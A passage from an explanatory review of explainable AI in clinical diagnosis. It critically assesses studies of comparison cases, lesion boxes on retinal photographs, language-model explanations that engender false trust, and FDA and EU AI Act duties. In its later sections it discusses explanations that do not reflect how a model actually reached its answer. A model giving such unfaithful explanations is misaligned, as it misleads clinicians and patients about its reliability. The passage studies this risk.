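Most of the benefit came from the suggested diagnosis. When the suggestion was right, adding the confirmed cases raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence intervals with and without them largely overlap (57% to 81% and 51% to 76%). When the suggestion was wrong, the confirmed cases added nothing. Solomon and colleagues report 70% as the design's overall accuracy, but that figure covers only right suggestions. Weighting right and wrong suggestions by how often each occurred gives about 55%, compared with 52% for the suggestion alone.

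Solomon and colleagues infer from the last column that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the classifier was wrong. The data can't establish this, because the physicians were right on only 24% of those X-rays without help, which left little room for wrong suggestions to lower their accuracy. Each physician also saw only about one wrong suggestion with each kind of help.

The researchers also report that when physicians had little confidence in their diagnosis, accuracy was about 30% with confirmed cases, 15% with the suggestion alone and 10% with a relevance map. However, physicians rated their confidence after seeing the help, which may have affected which diagnoses they felt unsure about. The three groups of low-confidence cases may therefore not be comparable.

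All four comparison images show the suggested disease, which is probably a weakness of the design. They help a physician decide whether the X-ray could show fluid around the lung, for example, but not whether another diagnosis fits better. A neurologist who compared a patient's scan with four confirmed cases of Alzheimer's disease would have the same problem, because the hippocampus might look small in all five scans. Adding confirmed cases of frontotemporal dementia could help the neurologist notice a better match.

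Prinster and colleagues' experiment is also a reason for caution, because boxes worked better than typical cases when the advice was right. Radiologists, not a classifier, supplied those boxes, so the quality of the marking may matter more than whether an explanation marks the image or compares it with other cases.

### Marking lesions in the retina

A system for eye screening comes closer to the highlighted path in the maze. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, built a classifier for early diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. The classifier divides a photograph of the retina into small overlapping patches and calculates the evidence for disease, e, in each one. The average over all N patches determines the prediction:

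score = (1/N) × Σᵢ e(i)

During training, the researchers added a penalty to the usual measure of prediction error:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σᵢ |e(i)|

The penalty pushes the evidence in most patches towards zero, so the prediction depends mainly on a few patches. The program draws boxes around the patches with the most evidence, up to a maximum of 12. As in Zhang and Tang's dementia classifier, the values are part of the calculation, so the boxes show patches that contributed to the prediction.

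The classifier was right on 90.6% of test images, slightly below the 91.4% for a standard network. On images that three ophthalmologists had annotated, 94% of its boxes contained a lesion, compared with 66% of the boxes that the researchers derived from the standard network with guided backpropagation.

Six ophthalmologists then graded 60 images with each level of help. A third of the images were healthy, a third showed mild disease and a third showed moderate disease. The classifier was right on 75% of each group.

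| Help | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, healthy | Accuracy, mild disease | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Prediction and its confidence | 75.8% | 84.2% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
| Prediction, confidence and boxes | 78.6% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

The prediction significantly improved overall accuracy, but the further gain of 2.8 points from the boxes was not significant. No form of help had a significant effect on accuracy for images with moderate disease. For mild disease, the ophthalmologists did significantly better than unaided only when they had boxes, but the difference between having boxes and having the prediction alone could be due to chance.

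The clearest effect of the boxes was to cut the time per image by about a quarter, as one would expect if they showed the ophthalmologists where to look. But Djoumessi and colleagues do not report randomising the order of the three tasks, so practice may explain part of the speedup. Three of the six ophthalmologists also co-wrote the study.

When the classifier was wrong, neither form of help had a detectable effect on accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the classifier's errors did no harm, but they had only 90 readings of wrongly classified images at each level of help, too few to rule out a change of 10 percentage points. On these images too, the ophthalmologists decided faster with boxes than with the prediction alone, but the study doesn't show that they used any of the time saved to catch errors.

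Like the true sentence about a small hippocampus, boxes can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong. Two clinicians examined 30 retinal images that the classifier had confidently but wrongly labelled as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, but these were too few or too mild for a diagnosis.

This approach suits the retina much better than the brain. Early retinopathy causes small, separate lesions, and an ophthalmologist can see whether a box contains one. Brain atrophy varies in degree and spreads over large areas, so a reader shown a box around a temporal lobe still has to judge how much the tissue has shrunk. Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give poor explanations when lesions cover much of the retina.

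### When readers cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who were unlikely to be able to check the answers they were shown. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers. The five groups had 25 people each, and none of the tasks involved medicine or images.

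| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was just as large with the full reasoning trace, and it was larger with every kind of explanation than with none. The group without an explanation also had the highest rate of false trust (47.3%), which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were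 wrong.

The group shown two-sided explanations did accept wrong answers least often, and accepting a wrong answer is the error that matters most when a classifier misses a disease. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point gap between this group and the one without explanations could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are worth testing with doctors. AD-CARE already lists evidence for and against its diagnosis, and a template could do the same by reporting normal regions as well as abnormal ones.

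Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what an explanation revealed. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different language model had written the argument after the answer was complete, so the argument could not show how the first model had worked. Narrators for brain-scan classifiers have the same limitation.

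### General warnings and legal duties

A developer can also warn users in advance about what a system does badly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this on 418 lay people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated 15 predictions about skin lesions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a relevance map. Before starting, some participants saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. Another group saw both and also learned that blurring or rotating a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

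The warning affected how much people trusted individual predictions and, on some measures, how closely their trust matched the system's performance, but the pattern was inconsistent. It had no significant effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. The examples alone had no clear effect on trust, and people's trust did not match the system's performance more closely over the 15 cases. The particular cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Participants rated their trust but made no diagnoses, so the study doesn't show whether a warning reduces overreliance. A general warning also doesn't help a reader identify which prediction is wrong.

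Designers can instead make it harder to skip the check, for example by making people wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures led people to accept less wrong advice, but also less right advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

Official texts ask developers to tell clinicians a lot about such software, but they do not explicitly require explanations to be faithful. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate some decision-support software as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyses a medical image remains a device however good its explanations are. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software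 Functions* (2025), still a non-binding draft in July 2026, recommends that labelling explain what the output means, how well the device performs overall and in important subgroups, and what its known limitations are. The FDA also warns in the draft that poorly designed or unvalidated explainability tools could "significantly mislead users" and asks developers to test them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes most diagnostic software as high-risk. It requires developers to state the system's accuracy and known risks, make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and help the people overseeing it stay aware of overreliance. Under the Act, these duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has since proposed a delay. Fluent but unfaithful text could probably meet the wording of both the draft and the Act if the accompanying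 information were accurate and doctors understood the output. It would be more likely to fail if regulators expected developers to test whether the text reflects the classifier's workings and whether doctors who read it still catch wrong outputs.
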